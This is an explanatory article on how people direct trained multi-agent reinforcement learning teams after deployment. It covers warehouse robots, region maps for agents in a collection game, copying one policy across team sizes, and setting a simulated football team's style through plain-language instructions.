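# How people manage teams of trained AI agents after deployment

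## What a trained agent team is and why its managers need controls

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. An agent team is several agents that act in the same place at the same time and whose results depend on one another. One common way to build a team is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which the agents practise together, usually in a simulator, and a learning algorithm adjusts them toward behaviour that earned rewards. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) lists traffic lights, self-driving cars, energy use and vehicle fleets among the applications.

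A team of trained agents normally stops learning before it starts work. It keeps the behaviour it had at the end of training, while the building, the workload and the wishes of the people around it keep changing. A manager has to run the team through those changes, and may know nothing about how the training went.

### Twelve robots in a warehouse

Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, trained teams for the warehouse-equipment company Dematic. In the smaller version of one of their simulators, eight vehicles and four picking robots serve 160 storage positions, and 20 of the stored containers are requested at any moment. A vehicle drives to a container, a picking robot meets it there and lifts the container aboard, and the vehicle carries the load to one of ten stations where a person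 takes out the goods. A vehicle that arrives without a picking robot has to wait. The twelve robots are a team because they depend on each other to move the containers.

Each robot is one agent. At every time step it receives an observation, which includes the position and destination of all twelve robots. Its action is to choose where to go next, and an ordinary route-finding program drives it there. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, here a neural network with two layers of 64 units. The reward is a number that the designers attach to events. A vehicle gets +1 for delivering a container, a picking robot gets +0.1 for each loading or unloading, and every robot loses 0.001 per time step, which favours speed.

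Training ran for 10,000 simulated episodes. Every 250 steps, the algorithm adjusted the weights (the numbers inside the networks) to make choices that had led to high rewards more likely. Wong and colleagues explain why training a team is harder than training one robot. All the agents learn at once, so the best choice for one keeps changing as the others do, and a good group result doesn't show whose choice produced it. The usual remedy is to give the learning algorithm access to everything during training, while each policy uses only what its own agent will be able to observe at work. The best trained team in this small warehouse picked 66.7 order lines an hour (an order line is one product and its quantity), compared with 52.7 for a hand-written rule that sends the nearest vehicle.

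Once the team is trained and running, its weights stay fixed and rewards no longer have any effect. The policy still reacts to events. For example, a vehicle will head for a new container when a request for it comes in. But if the same observations recur a year later, the network will give each action the same probability as before.

### The standard model

Researchers usually describe a cooperative team as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives, it is a list of nine things, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩ (with Ωᵢ here for his observation sets):

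- I is the set of agents, here the twelve robots.
- S is the set of states. One state is a full description of the warehouse at one moment.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action **a** holds one action for each agent.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that state s turns into s′ after joint action **a**.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the new state.
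- H is the number of steps, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Agent i cannot see the state directly, so its local policy πᵢ chooses an action using only its history hᵢ, the record of its own actions and observations: πᵢ(hᵢ) = aᵢ. The local policies together form the joint policy π. Training searches for the joint policy with the highest expected total reward, V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ)], where t runs from 0 to H − 1. The Dematic warehouse fits a closely related model in which each robot has its own reward.

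Finding the best joint policy is extremely hard because the number of possible policies grows so quickly. For example, if two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent can encounter 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories. That allows 2⁷ = 128 policies per agent and 16,384 pairs. Over five steps, there are more than four billion billion pairs. In practice, developers therefore accept a joint policy that works well in simulated conditions, without proof of how it will perform in others.

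### Changes in the world and changes of mind

The model helps distinguish two kinds of change that a manager faces. An environmental change alters the parts of the model that the world supplies, which are the set of agents, the states, the transitions and the observations. Examples include new shelving, a broken-down vehicle and a different stream of orders. In *Late Autumn*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shift in demand can affect performance. They had language-model coding agents tune a conventional route planner to one warehouse floor where half the tasks brought goods in and half took them out. The six tuned planners beat the original by 22 to 60 percent. When the researchers changed the mix to 80 percent outbound, four of the planners beat the original by only 3 to 10 percent, and the other two did 6 percent worse than it.

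A social change alters R, or the actions that people will tolerate, and can leave everything else unchanged. Suppose the residents behind the warehouse complain about noise at the two stations nearest their houses, and the company promises to keep those stations idle after ten in the evening. The floor, the robots, the orders and everything the robots observe stay the same. The company's wishes entered the system only as rewards during training, and the running team has no way to observe them, so it will keep delivering efficiently to those stations after ten.

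### The argument for simple human controls

The case for giving managers direct controls over a trained team comes down to four premises.

1. Conditions change after deployment, both in the environment and in what people want.
2. Retraining is too slow and costly to answer each change.
3. Nobody can edit learned coordination by hand.
4. The people responsible for a team are seldom machine-learning experts.

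If all four premises hold, managers need controls that a non-expert can use and that work on the team as it is. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara, 2026) starts from much the same reasoning. But some of the premises are stronger than others.

Tang and colleagues dispute that conditions change much. They write that a real warehouse's layout and processes rarely change, which makes it worthwhile to tune a planner to one site. They are probably right about walls and shelves, but their own demand experiment is evidence against extending the point to orders. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Robotic Cellular Warehousing Systems*, also describe warehouses where new products join an order while a robot is already collecting it. None of this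 addresses social change, which can happen while the layout stays the same.

People can easily overestimate the time and money that retraining takes. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, trained a separate policy for each fleet size, and the longest run took about four days on a single graphics processor. That is far too slow for a promise that takes effect tonight, but a warehouse operator could afford it. The amount of training grows faster when a team must also learn to follow instructions, because the number of instruction combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Takahagi and colleagues shortened this training by starting a five-agent team from a policy that had already learned in a team of four. After 5,000 practice episodes, it scored higher than a team that had learned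 from scratch for 50,000.

The part of the premise that still holds is mostly about time and trust. At the start of that shortened retraining, the agents' total rewards were negative, because the procedure reset their random exploration to its maximum and agents in that game lose points only for collisions. No one would allow such collisions on a real floor, so retraining needs a simulator that already reflects the new conditions. Someone then has to check the result. Tang and colleagues observe that a change reaches physical robots only after an engineer understands and trusts it, and a faster processor does not shorten that step much.

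The claim that nobody can edit learned coordination by hand seems right for neural networks. One Dematic robot's policy has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights between its two layers, and no single weight represents "stay away from station 3". Wai, Geng and colleagues write that not understanding the inner workings of such systems limits where people can apply them and how far they can rely on them. Editing a team is harder still because each policy adapted to the others during training, so after a change to one robot, the rest may rely on behavior that no longer occurs.

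A firm can avoid the problem by not using learned coordination. Earlier research normally assumed that coordination would be programmed. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, describes a warehouse whose designer programs the robots with "social laws", such as traffic rules and a duty to put every tool back. Adding a law there means adding code. The planner that Tang and colleagues worked on is also ordinary code. Their coding agents improved it in campaigns of 7 to 34 hours, and the typical improving step changed 27 lines, which an expert can read. Programmed coordination is a serious alternative for warehouses, although the researchers have not yet tested the rewritten planners on physical robots. It does not help firms that already run a learned team.

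The evidence for the last premise, about expertise, is indirect. Tang and colleagues report that operators run one general planner at many sites because experts cannot tune it for each site. If there are too few experts to visit every warehouse, some warehouses presumably run without one on shift.

### Rival answers

Training for robustness is the most direct challenge to the premise that conditions change. Its advocates accept that conditions vary, but they want to include the variation in training, or find a policy that tolerates it, so that a change after deployment is nothing new to the team. This approach has had some success. In a system that Zheng and colleagues built, a network ranks the robots and a conventional planner then plans their routes in that order. The researchers trained the network with 120 robots on one floor, then tested it without further training with other fleet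 sizes and on four rearranged floors. The rearrangements included, for example, longer aisles and swapped inbound and outbound docks. On every rearranged floor, the system moved more goods than the same planner with random rankings. It cannot yet be used on a floor of a different size, because the network learned a separate code for each position on the map.

A trained team can adapt to losing a member but still need retraining when its task changes. In *Defensive Escort Teams via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), simulated robots learned to shield a moving payload in groups of one to six. When an escort dropped out midway, and when one joined later, the rest rearranged themselves in about three seconds each time. But when the researchers wanted a somewhat different task, with no penalty for letting obstacles come close to the payload, they changed the reward and trained again.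 Designers can train a team in advance to handle a lost robot, but they can prepare it for a change in what people want only if they guess that change beforehand and give the policy an input that signals it, which serves as a control.

If a team never stops learning, its managers don't have to wait for a separate, expensive round of retraining. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue for continued learning in *Alignment by Socialization*, using a mathematical model of an agent that must repeatedly choose between finishing its task and keeping to a rule of conduct. The agent counts how often people rewarded each choice in each kind of situation and acts in those proportions. Because human judgments shift, they recommend that this process, which they call socialization, continue after deployment.

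Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks on human-style rewards and then switched to rewards for task completion alone. A network that kept rehearsing its whole history broke the rule with probability 0.12 after about 21 further exposures to each situation. Networks that learned only from the newest observation broke it with probability above 0.97 after three or four. The manager who promised quiet stations from tonight would have trouble with either kind of learner, because one with a long memory is slow to follow a change of mind and one with a short memory soon loses what it learned before. Learning a ban by experience also involves breaking it. In the model, a learner that starts out neutral commits about 4.5 violations on average over 139 encounters with a situation in which people never reward the forbidden action. Brennan and colleagues recommend built-in prohibitions where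 the designer is sure of the rule.

The model also has one agent type and two actions, and it includes no coordination. If twelve robots all kept learning on the job, each would again face teammates whose behaviour keeps changing. The proposal still needs people to supply the judgments, and it gives the manager a slow control in place of a quick one.

The argument also assumes that a person must redirect the team. Even if its four premises are true, an automated manager, a program that directs the other agents, could do this instead. Krnjaic and colleagues have already trained such a program to assign each robot a zone, but it learned from the robots' rewards, so it too would send vehicles to the noisy stations unless somebody told it about the neighbours.

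### Four places to act

A manager who does want to redirect a trained team, and cannot touch the weights, can act at four points.

The first place a manager can look for a control is the policy's input. If the network learned to use an extra signal, such as a map of the area where each robot should work, the manager can change the map to change the robots' behaviour without changing the network's weights. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulated football, using a set of style parameters derived from a written sentence. Such a signal is useful only if someone foresaw the need for it and varied it during training.

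Filtering the networks' output needs no such foresight. The Dematic networks score every possible destination, and a hand-written filter removes pointless ones, such as places that no request concerns, before the robot chooses. A manager's rule could remove the two noisy stations after ten o'clock in the same way, so no vehicle would choose them. But the filter does not teach the team to plan around the closure, so queues may form at the remaining stations. Krnjaic and colleagues noticed a similar drawback in their own filter, which prevents picking robots from going ahead to wait for a vehicle.

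A third way to control the team is to change its structure, which includes the number of agents, the zone each one serves, and which agents work together. The manager can withdraw three vehicles or regroup the pickers without changing any agent's policy. Whether the team still functions afterward depends on how much variety it met in training, so making a team more robust also helps people control it.

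The last point is the network's internal state. Many policies condense an agent's history into values that change at every step while the weights stay fixed. If those values still reflect a blocked aisle an hour after someone cleared it, the robot may keep taking the long way round. Correcting the values would fix the behaviour without retraining, but someone must first work out which ones encode the mistake.

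## Telling each agent where to work in a collection game

Since 2023, a group at Waseda University in Tokyo has been developing a way to control agents through their inputs. The manager gives each agent a map that marks the area where it should work.

In the latest paper in the series, Takahagi and colleagues give a reason for such a control that is specific to jobs like patrolling and collection, where several agents divide up one space. Moving one agent to a new area may leave a gap behind it or send it into another agent's path. Earlier researchers had steered single learning agents with human guidance, sentences or programs, but those methods do not deal with gaps and overlaps. Others had trained teams to tolerate changes in membership, but gave the manager no way to direct them.

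### From a fixed territory to a map

The group tests its ideas in an object collection game. Agents move up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and objects. An agent that steps onto an object collects it and earns one point, and a new object appears somewhere else. An agent loses a point for hitting a wall or another agent, and other moves don't change its score. Each agent sees only the seven-by-seven square of cells around it.

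Motokawa and Sugawara (2023), in *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight agents to divide up a 25-by-25 grid containing two types of object. Two agents earned points only for one type, and only in two diagonally opposite quarters of the grid. Two more earned points only for the other type, in the remaining quarters. The last four earned points for both types, two of them in the top half and two in the bottom. Each agent had to learn its territory from the points alone, over 5,000 training episodes. No input marked the territory, so to move an agent the designers would have had to change the rewards and train again.

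The DA6-X network was designed to make agents' decisions easier for people to interpret, but it turned out to be useful for control. It has two stages. The first, the conditional module, condenses background facts, such as the agent's position on the whole grid, into a short list of numbers called the saliency vector. The second stage combines this vector with the agent's view of nearby cells to estimate how much each of the four moves is worth. The vector affects how the second stage weighs the nearby cells, so an agent in the same surroundings can act differently when the background facts differ.

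The pair's other paper that year, *Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through External High-Level Instruction* (2023), added the agent's territory to the background facts given to the network. The new network, sfDA6-X, has an extra input called a destination channel, a grid the size of the floor with a 1 in every cell where the agent should collect and a 0 everywhere else. Motokawa and Sugawara expected the instructions to come from "system designers or users" and called the result "preliminary but promising".

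### How points teach an agent to follow its map

At the start of each practice episode, the training program gives every agent its own map, which marks each cell 0 or 1. An agent gets a point for an object only if its map marks that object's cell 1.

Suppose an agent stands just to the right of the floor's centre line, with one object in the next cell to its right and a second three cells to its left. Training discounts later points, so a point loses a tenth of its value with each move of delay.

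- With a map that covers the whole floor, the agent should go right. It gets 1 point at once and reaches the other object on its fifth move, when the point is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66. The total is 1.66. Going left first would give 0.81 + 0.53 = 1.34.
- With a map that covers only the left half, the agent should go left. The object on the right is worth nothing. Going left at once gives 0.9² = 0.81, and going right first would delay that point until it was worth 0.66.

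The agent sees the same cells in both cases, and only the map differs. During training the network learns to predict the value of each move, and its predictions here will keep being wrong unless it uses the map. The agent's "obedience" is just this learned use of the map, and it needs no separate reward for following orders.

The boundary that an agent learns this way is soft. An agent that enters the zeros loses only time, since there is no penalty for being there. It may even gain by picking up objects there in passing, because the replacements could appear inside its own region. So a destination channel tells an agent where to collect but does not forbid anything. The warehouse firm that promised its neighbours quiet stations after ten would do better with a rule that removes those stations from the robots' choices. Such a rule would also be better for keeping real vehicles out of an area.

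Tying the points to the map has an advantage, because an agent earns nothing for merely staying inside its region. With other kinds of regional instructions, agents can go to the right place without doing their work there. *ICCO* (2025), a paper on guiding robot teams with language, directed simulated agents to one quadrant of a field after another. Two teams trained with versions of QMIX, a standard method for cooperative agents, moved within the right quadrant but failed to carry resources home or defend against invaders. The team using the paper's own method did both jobs but kept to the quadrant only approximately.

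### Covering the gaps

An sfDA6-X agent receives only its own map, so when a manager sends most of the team to one side, the remaining agent has no information about where the others are supposed to be. To fix this, the Waseda group added a second map in a 2025 version called sfDA7-X. Takahagi and colleagues call this map an aggregated destination channel. It is the cell-by-cell sum of all the other agents' maps. An agent without an instruction gets a map of all ones, so it may collect anywhere.

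For example, a manager has three agents on a floor of four columns and two rows. The manager sends agents 1 and 2 to the left half and gives agent 3 no instruction.

| Agent | Own map (top row / bottom row) | Sum of the others' maps (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 0 0 / 1 1 0 0 | 2 2 1 1 / 2 2 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 / 1 1 0 0 | 2 2 1 1 / 2 2 1 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 1 | 2 2 0 0 / 2 2 0 0 |

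The two zeros in each row of agent 3's summed map mark the right half of the floor, where no other agent is working. Agent 3 can earn points on either side, but on the left it would compete with two other agents for the same objects and risk colliding with them. After enough training, its policy sends it right when the summed map looks like this. It learns to do so from its own points, without a team reward for covering the floor.

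The game's rules give a team reason to work on both sides. A new object replaces each collected one and can appear on either side, so objects pile up on the right when nobody collects there. The 2026 version of the game has 80 objects. If 40 start on each side and replacements land evenly, every two collections on the left leave one fewer object there and one more on the right, on average. A team that worked only on the left would empty it after about 80 collections. Teams of three collect almost 120 objects in an episode, so they need somebody on the right. Some of the replacements for objects collected there also appear on the left.

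A practical drawback of the summed map is that the system must know every agent's current map while the team is running. If the manager in the example moves agent 2 to the right half, the inputs of all three agents change. The sum can also hide how the other agents divide the area. After that move, agent 3 would see a 1 in every cell, just as it would if the others had the upper and lower halves.

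### The cost of practising every combination

The 2026 experiments use five maps: the whole floor and its left, right, upper and lower halves. In each episode, the program picks a map at random for each agent, so a team of N agents has n = 5ᴺ possible combinations. Takahagi and colleagues calculated how long it would take for every combination to come up at least once.

With n combinations, the chance that a particular one does not come up in an episode is 1 − 1/n, and the chance that it never comes up in T episodes is (1 − 1/n)ᵀ. The average number of combinations still missing after T episodes is therefore n(1 − 1/n)ᵀ. When this average falls to about 0.01, there is roughly a 99 percent chance that none are missing. Reaching that point takes approximately n × ln(100n) episodes, where ln is the natural logarithm. For three agents, n is 125 and this is about 1,200 episodes; the exact figure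 is in the table.

| Agents | Combinations | Episodes to meet them all (99% chance) | Episodes of training from scratch in the 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 1,174 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 625 | 6,894 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 39,517 | 50,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 222,756 | none |
| 8 | 390,625 | 6,826,419 | none |

With each extra agent, covering every combination once takes more than five times as many episodes. At 200 moves an episode, the eight-agent team would need about 1.4 billion moves, some 228 times as many as the four-agent team used in its whole training.

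The arithmetic is correct, but it is a poor guide to how much training a team needs. Agents may not learn to handle a combination by training on it once, and a network can often handle a combination it never trained on because it has trained on similar ones.

The count also treats as different some combinations that an agent's network cannot tell apart. The network receives the agent's own map and the sum of its teammates' maps, so which teammate has which map doesn't affect the input. In a team of eight, the seven teammates can have 330 different mixes of the five maps. Multiplying by the agent's own five maps gives at most 1,650 different inputs, compared with 390,625 combinations. Training takes so long mainly because the random draw hardly ever produces a lopsided mix, such as seven teammates all on the left. Drawing lopsided mixes more often might shorten training considerably, but this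 is untested.

### One policy copied into every agent

Takahagi and colleagues instead trained one team and reused the result at other team sizes. This was impossible with the sfDA7-X network, which received its view of nearby cells as a stack of grids, one for each agent plus one for obstacles and one for objects. A network trained in a team of four therefore takes six grids, but a team of five needs seven.

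The new version, sfDA8-X, marks all the nearby agents on a single grid, so the stack has three grids whatever the size of the team. An agent can no longer tell which teammate is next to it, and this might have harmed coordination. To check, the researchers trained four-agent teams with the old and new versions on a grid of 49 by 25 cells. Both kinds of team earned almost the same reward and collected almost the same number of objects.

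Each agent in the four-agent team learned its own policy. The researchers picked one of the four, called the source policy, and copied its weights into every agent of a new team with three, four or five members. These agents had the same policy but still acted differently because their positions and maps differed.

In the test, one agent was assigned the whole floor and all the others were assigned the same half. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes with each of the four halves and compared the copied teams with baseline teams trained from scratch at their own size. The figures for the copied teams are averages over the source policies.

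| Agents | Baseline's reward | Copied team's reward | Change in reward | Change in objects collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.1 | 116.1 | +12.56% | −0.19% |
| 4 | 141.5 | 131.5 | −7.07% | −6.73% |
| 5 | 145.6 | 140.3 | −3.60% | −2.78% |

A team of three using a policy copied from a team of four did better than the baseline, whose policies had practised in a team of three. Both teams collected about 118 objects per episode, but the baseline's reward was 14.7 points lower than its number of objects, compared with 1.6 points for the copied team. Since moves carry no penalty, most or all of those lost points must have come from collisions. The baseline had practised for only 10,000 episodes, compared with 30,000 for the copied policy. Takahagi and colleagues also conclude that the baseline had learned to collect in the right places but had not had enough practice at avoiding other agents.

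The 12.56 percent gain mostly reflects a weak baseline. The researchers later gave some teams extra training that began from a copied policy, which provides a stronger baseline. The best three-agent team trained this way had a reward of 133.3 and the best five-agent team 161.4, and the copied teams were about 13 percent worse at both sizes. Part of that difference comes from the choice of source, since the extra training started from the best of the four policies. When copied from that policy, teams of three to five agents beat their original baselines without extra training. A manager who could test all four policies would do better than the averages in the table.

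The four-agent row is the clearest measure of the loss caused by copying itself, because the team size did not change. Some of that loss seems to come from agents being too similar. Takahagi and colleagues made heat maps of where each agent collected objects, with one agent free to roam and the rest assigned to the left half. When each agent had its own policy, those on the left tended to specialise in different parts of it. When they all had the same policy, they spread evenly over the whole left half, so they worked the same cells. The free agent went to the right in both cases, as expected from the summed map.

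Those heat maps are the main evidence on compliance. They clearly show that the agents mostly collected where their instructions sent them, but the researchers did not calculate a compliance percentage. They also did not test a team without instructions, so the results don't show how many fewer objects the team collects when a manager sends most of the agents to one side.

### Retraining from a copy

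If a 13 percent loss is too much, the copied policy can be a starting point for further learning, called a warm start. The researchers claim that warm starts cut training by up to 90 percent, because the five-agent team did better after 5,000 episodes with a warm start than after 50,000 episodes from scratch. The three-agent team improved even faster. After 3,000 episodes, its reward was 125.9, 22 percent higher than the baseline's after 10,000, and it collected 8 percent more objects.

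The 90 percent saving excludes the 30,000 episodes used to train the source policy. A firm that wanted only a five-agent team would need 35,000 episodes instead of 50,000, a saving of 30 percent. For a firm that wanted only a three-agent team, training from scratch would be much shorter. The saving is large when a firm needs several team sizes. Training teams of three, four and five from scratch took 90,000 episodes, while training one four-agent team and using short warm starts for the other two sizes comes to 38,000.

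Longer training didn't always help. The five-agent team's reward peaked at 161.4 after 20,000 episodes and had fallen to 150.0 by 50,000. Takahagi and colleagues suspect overfitting, where a network adapts so closely to its training episodes that it gets worse at others. Someone using this method would need to test the team at intervals and keep the best version, which adds work for the experts whose workload the method is meant to reduce.

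### Teams of six and eight

The researchers also copied a four-agent policy into teams of six and eight. They assigned two agents in each team to the whole floor and the others to the lower half. Heat maps show that the two free agents concentrated on the upper half, where there were no other agents, while the rest collected in the lower half. This is good evidence that the instructions still work in a team twice as large as the one in training, because the summed map then has values the policy never encountered in training. The sum can't exceed 3 in any cell with four agents, but it reaches 7 in the lower half with eight agents and these instructions.

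It is unclear how well the larger teams did their job. The researchers had no baseline, since training one at those sizes would have been too expensive, and they evaluated these teams only by their heat maps. The heat maps show where the agents collected objects but not how often they collided, and collisions are the likely problem when six agents share half the floor with a policy that learned among three teammates. Reporting each team's total reward would have been useful even without a baseline, because it would show whether eight agents collected more than five.

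### New maps and real managers

The claim that a manager can direct the agents without retraining them holds up for a fixed team on a fixed floor. When the manager swaps one of the five maps for another, the agents go where they should. The number of agents can also change without retraining, though with some drawbacks. The remaining question is how far this control extends beyond the five maps.

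*Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through External High-Level Instruction* refers to control through "arbitrary instructions". A destination channel can certainly represent any shape, such as a single aisle or a ring around the loading dock. But Takahagi and colleagues trained and tested with the same five maps, and there is a specific reason to doubt that other shapes would work as well. The five maps are easy to tell apart. One cell in the upper left quarter, one in the upper right and one in the lower left are enough to identify them:

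| Map | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole floor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right half | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper half | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower half | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training doesn't require the network to use more than three of the grid's 1,225 cells. The network may have learned the general rule that a 1 means points, or it may equally have learned to recognise five patterns, in which case a map of a single aisle could produce almost any behaviour. The test results would be the same either way. Training with many random shapes, and testing with shapes left out of training, would settle which it learned.

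*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a similar test for a different sort of instruction. Each agent's task is an automaton, a small diagram of the things it must reach and avoid. The researchers tested trained teams on automata outside the training range. Teams of two generalised noticeably well to new tasks that only involved reaching things. In the four-agent settings, teams did better when their network had first learned to represent automata in a separate round of training. That extra round may be worth copying for maps, since a network that had already learned to represent thousands of shapes would be less likely to depend on three cells.

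Adapting to a new floor is harder. sfDA8-X takes in positions and maps as grids of exactly 49 by 25 cells, so a floor of another size would require changes to the network. Takahagi and colleagues trained and tested on one wall layout, and they list wider and more dynamic environments as future work.

No human manager took part in the 2026 experiments either. A program drew the maps during training, and the researchers chose the ones for the tests. Someone who has never trained a network could surely colour in half a floor plan, but the effects can be hard to foresee. A supervisor who wants more goods from the left side might reasonably assign every agent there. No agent would then be free to cover the right, and in this game the left side would run out of objects partway through the episode. It would be better to leave one agent without an instruction, but that is not obvious unless somebody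 explains how the summed map works.

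## Setting a football team's style with plain-language instructions

A manager can use a map to set where an agent works, but may also want to change how a team works. A football coach who wants to protect a lead, for example, tells the players to stay compact and take no risks. Sun and colleagues built a system called Language-Controlled Diverse Style Policies (LCDSP) that accepts such instructions for simulated five-a-side football. A small language model turns the coach's sentence into a list of numbers, which the players' policy takes as an extra input.

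### Earlier attempts to command players in English

*Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) describes work with three simulated footballers who had to keep the ball from two opponents. The software was meant to translate English advice into CLang, a formal language for coaching simulated teams. Each piece of advice then raised or lowered a player's estimate of how good an action was by 2 points. The translator got about a third of new sentences completely right.

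Hu, Yarats and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, used examples of human play instead of a formal language to train a network to follow instructions. They recorded 5,392 strategy games in which one person typed instructions and another moved the units. They then trained the network to imitate the second person, using 76,000 instructions paired with the moves that followed. When another network wrote the instructions, the network that followed them won 57.9 percent of games and lost 30.5 percent against a network trained to imitate human moves without reading instructions.

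An agent that only imitates people also learns their mistakes. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Wang and Wu, 2022) found that the human pairs in this game won only 47.2 percent of the time, against weak opponents. Its agent alternated between practising to win without commands and imitating the recorded players.

Sun and colleagues had no recordings of footballers obeying a coach to train on. They also couldn't train the players on sentences by trial and error, because that needs a reward for obeying, and it is hard to write a rule that decides whether a team has just played a patient passing game. They therefore trained the players on numbers alone and used a separate program to handle the sentences.

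### Settings that change the reward

The same network runs the four outfield players, and the game's built-in program plays the goalkeeper. At each of a match's 3,000 steps, a player chooses one of 19 actions, such as a short pass, a shot or a sprint. The policy is written π(a | s, ω), the probability of action a in state s when the style settings are ω. Training looks for the policy with the highest average value of

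Σₜ γᵗ r^ω(sₜ, aₜ),

where r^ω is a reward that depends on the settings and the discount γ is 0.999. The average runs over many matches, and the training program draws new settings before each one.

Sun and colleagues defined settings for ten kinds of behaviour. Eight are numbers between 0 and 1, covering winning, scoring, avoiding conceded goals, holding the ball, gaining possession, passing, the distance between players and how far forward the team stands. The other two are sets of on/off switches for types of shot and types of movement. Most settings work roughly like multipliers on a reward, but those for spacing and formation are targets that the team earns rewards for matching. Suppose an effective pass earns 0.1 times the passing setting, a goal earns 1 times the scoring setting, and a player can either pass safely or take a shot with a 5 percent chance of going in. With passing at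 1 and scoring at 0.2, the pass is worth more (0.1 against 0.01 for the shot). With passing at 0.1 and scoring at 1, the shot is worth more (0.05 against 0.01 for the pass). As with the region maps, the network can predict which action earns more only by using the settings.

To see what each setting does, the researchers set it to 0 or 1, kept the other numerical settings at 0.5, and played 1,000 matches against an opponent with random styles.

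| Setting moved | Statistic per match | Result at 0 | Result at 1 | Win rate at 0 | Win rate at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Goals scored | 1.39 | 3.55 | 34% | 59% |
| Avoiding conceded goals | Goals conceded | 10.91 | 1.02 | 22% | 54% |
| Gaining possession | Times the team won the ball | 20.55 | 19.99 | 46% | 49% |
| Passing | Passes | 130.9 | 149.8 | 50% | 47% |
| Spacing | Passes | 163.3 | 118.4 | 50% | 33% |
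| Formation | Goals conceded | 1.14 | 8.51 | 28% | 31% |

Most of the settings do what their names suggest, but a manager would have to learn some surprising effects. Turning the passing setting up from 0 to 1 increases passes by 14 percent, but moving the players from far apart to close together increases them by 38 percent. Turning up the possession setting slightly reduces how often the team wins the ball, probably because the team also loses the ball less often and so has fewer chances to win it back.

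The settings also work between their extremes. Sun and colleagues moved four of them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, again with 1,000 matches at each value, and the related statistics changed smoothly and almost linearly. A manager can therefore turn a setting up a little and expect a little more of the behaviour.

### Choosing which styles to practise

Eight numerical settings with only three values each allow 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, before counting the switches. Methods that train one policy for several competing goals usually handle two to four goals. Sun and colleagues dealt with the large number of combinations by training on some settings more than others, using a measure called entropy.

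Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions. It is zero if a player always picks the same action in a given situation and reaches its maximum, ln 19 ≈ 2.94, if all 19 actions are equally likely. For each value of a setting ωᵢ, the training program calculates the average entropy H(ωᵢ) while the other settings vary. It then draws that value with a probability proportional to exp(H_max − H(ωᵢ)), where H_max is the highest entropy for any value of that setting. If three values have entropies of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, their weights are 1, 1.65 and 2.72, so the value with the lowest entropy gets about half of the practice.

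The reasoning is that players become more decided as they learn a style. If they still choose almost at random after a lot of training, that setting may not describe a workable way of playing, and more practice on it would be wasted. But undecided players might instead need more practice. High entropy also doesn't always mean poor learning, because some behaviours leave players several good options, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge about holding the ball. The formula limits how uneven practice can become. Since entropy can't exceed 2.94, no value of a setting can get more than 19 times as much practice as another.

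The method's average total reward across styles, called expected utility, was 3.50, compared with 1.81 for sampling settings uniformly and 1.87 for LSDR, an earlier method that favours settings where the team already earns high rewards. It was also the strongest in matches with random styles. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 1,142 against 1,029 for uniform sampling, which corresponds to taking about 66 percent of the points in matches between the two.

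Part of this strength may come from practising winning styles more. Sun and colleagues report that the method tended to sample high values for scoring, avoiding conceded goals and formation. A cautious team that stays back and hardly tries to score needs low values for two of those settings, so it gets less practice than an attacking team.

### From "park the bus" to numbers

"Parking the bus" is football slang for putting nearly the whole team in front of its own goal. One test instruction for this tactic is for the team to take no risks, "filling the pitch with defensive bodies".

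The translator, called the Style Interpreter, passes the sentence through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general language model whose weights stay fixed. Another layer turns the result into a raw score Yᵢ for each setting. The language model also reads a fixed description of each setting, and a second small network turns that description into a scale γᵢ and a shift βᵢ. The final setting is γᵢ × Yᵢ + βᵢ. For example, a raw score of −0.4 for passing, with a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0.4, would give a passing setting of 0.2. Because the descriptions never change, the scale and shift are the same for every sentence after training, but they made the translator more accurate.

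The values below are illustrative, but they follow the pattern that Sun and colleagues describe for this tactic.

| Setting | Value | Effect on the players |
|---|---|---|
| Winning, scoring | 0.1 | Attacks earn almost nothing |
| Avoiding conceded goals | 1.0 | Each conceded goal costs the maximum |
| Holding the ball, gaining possession, passing | 0.2 | Little reason to build up play |
| Spacing | 0.2 | Players stay close together |
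| Formation | 0.3 | The team stays mostly in its own half |

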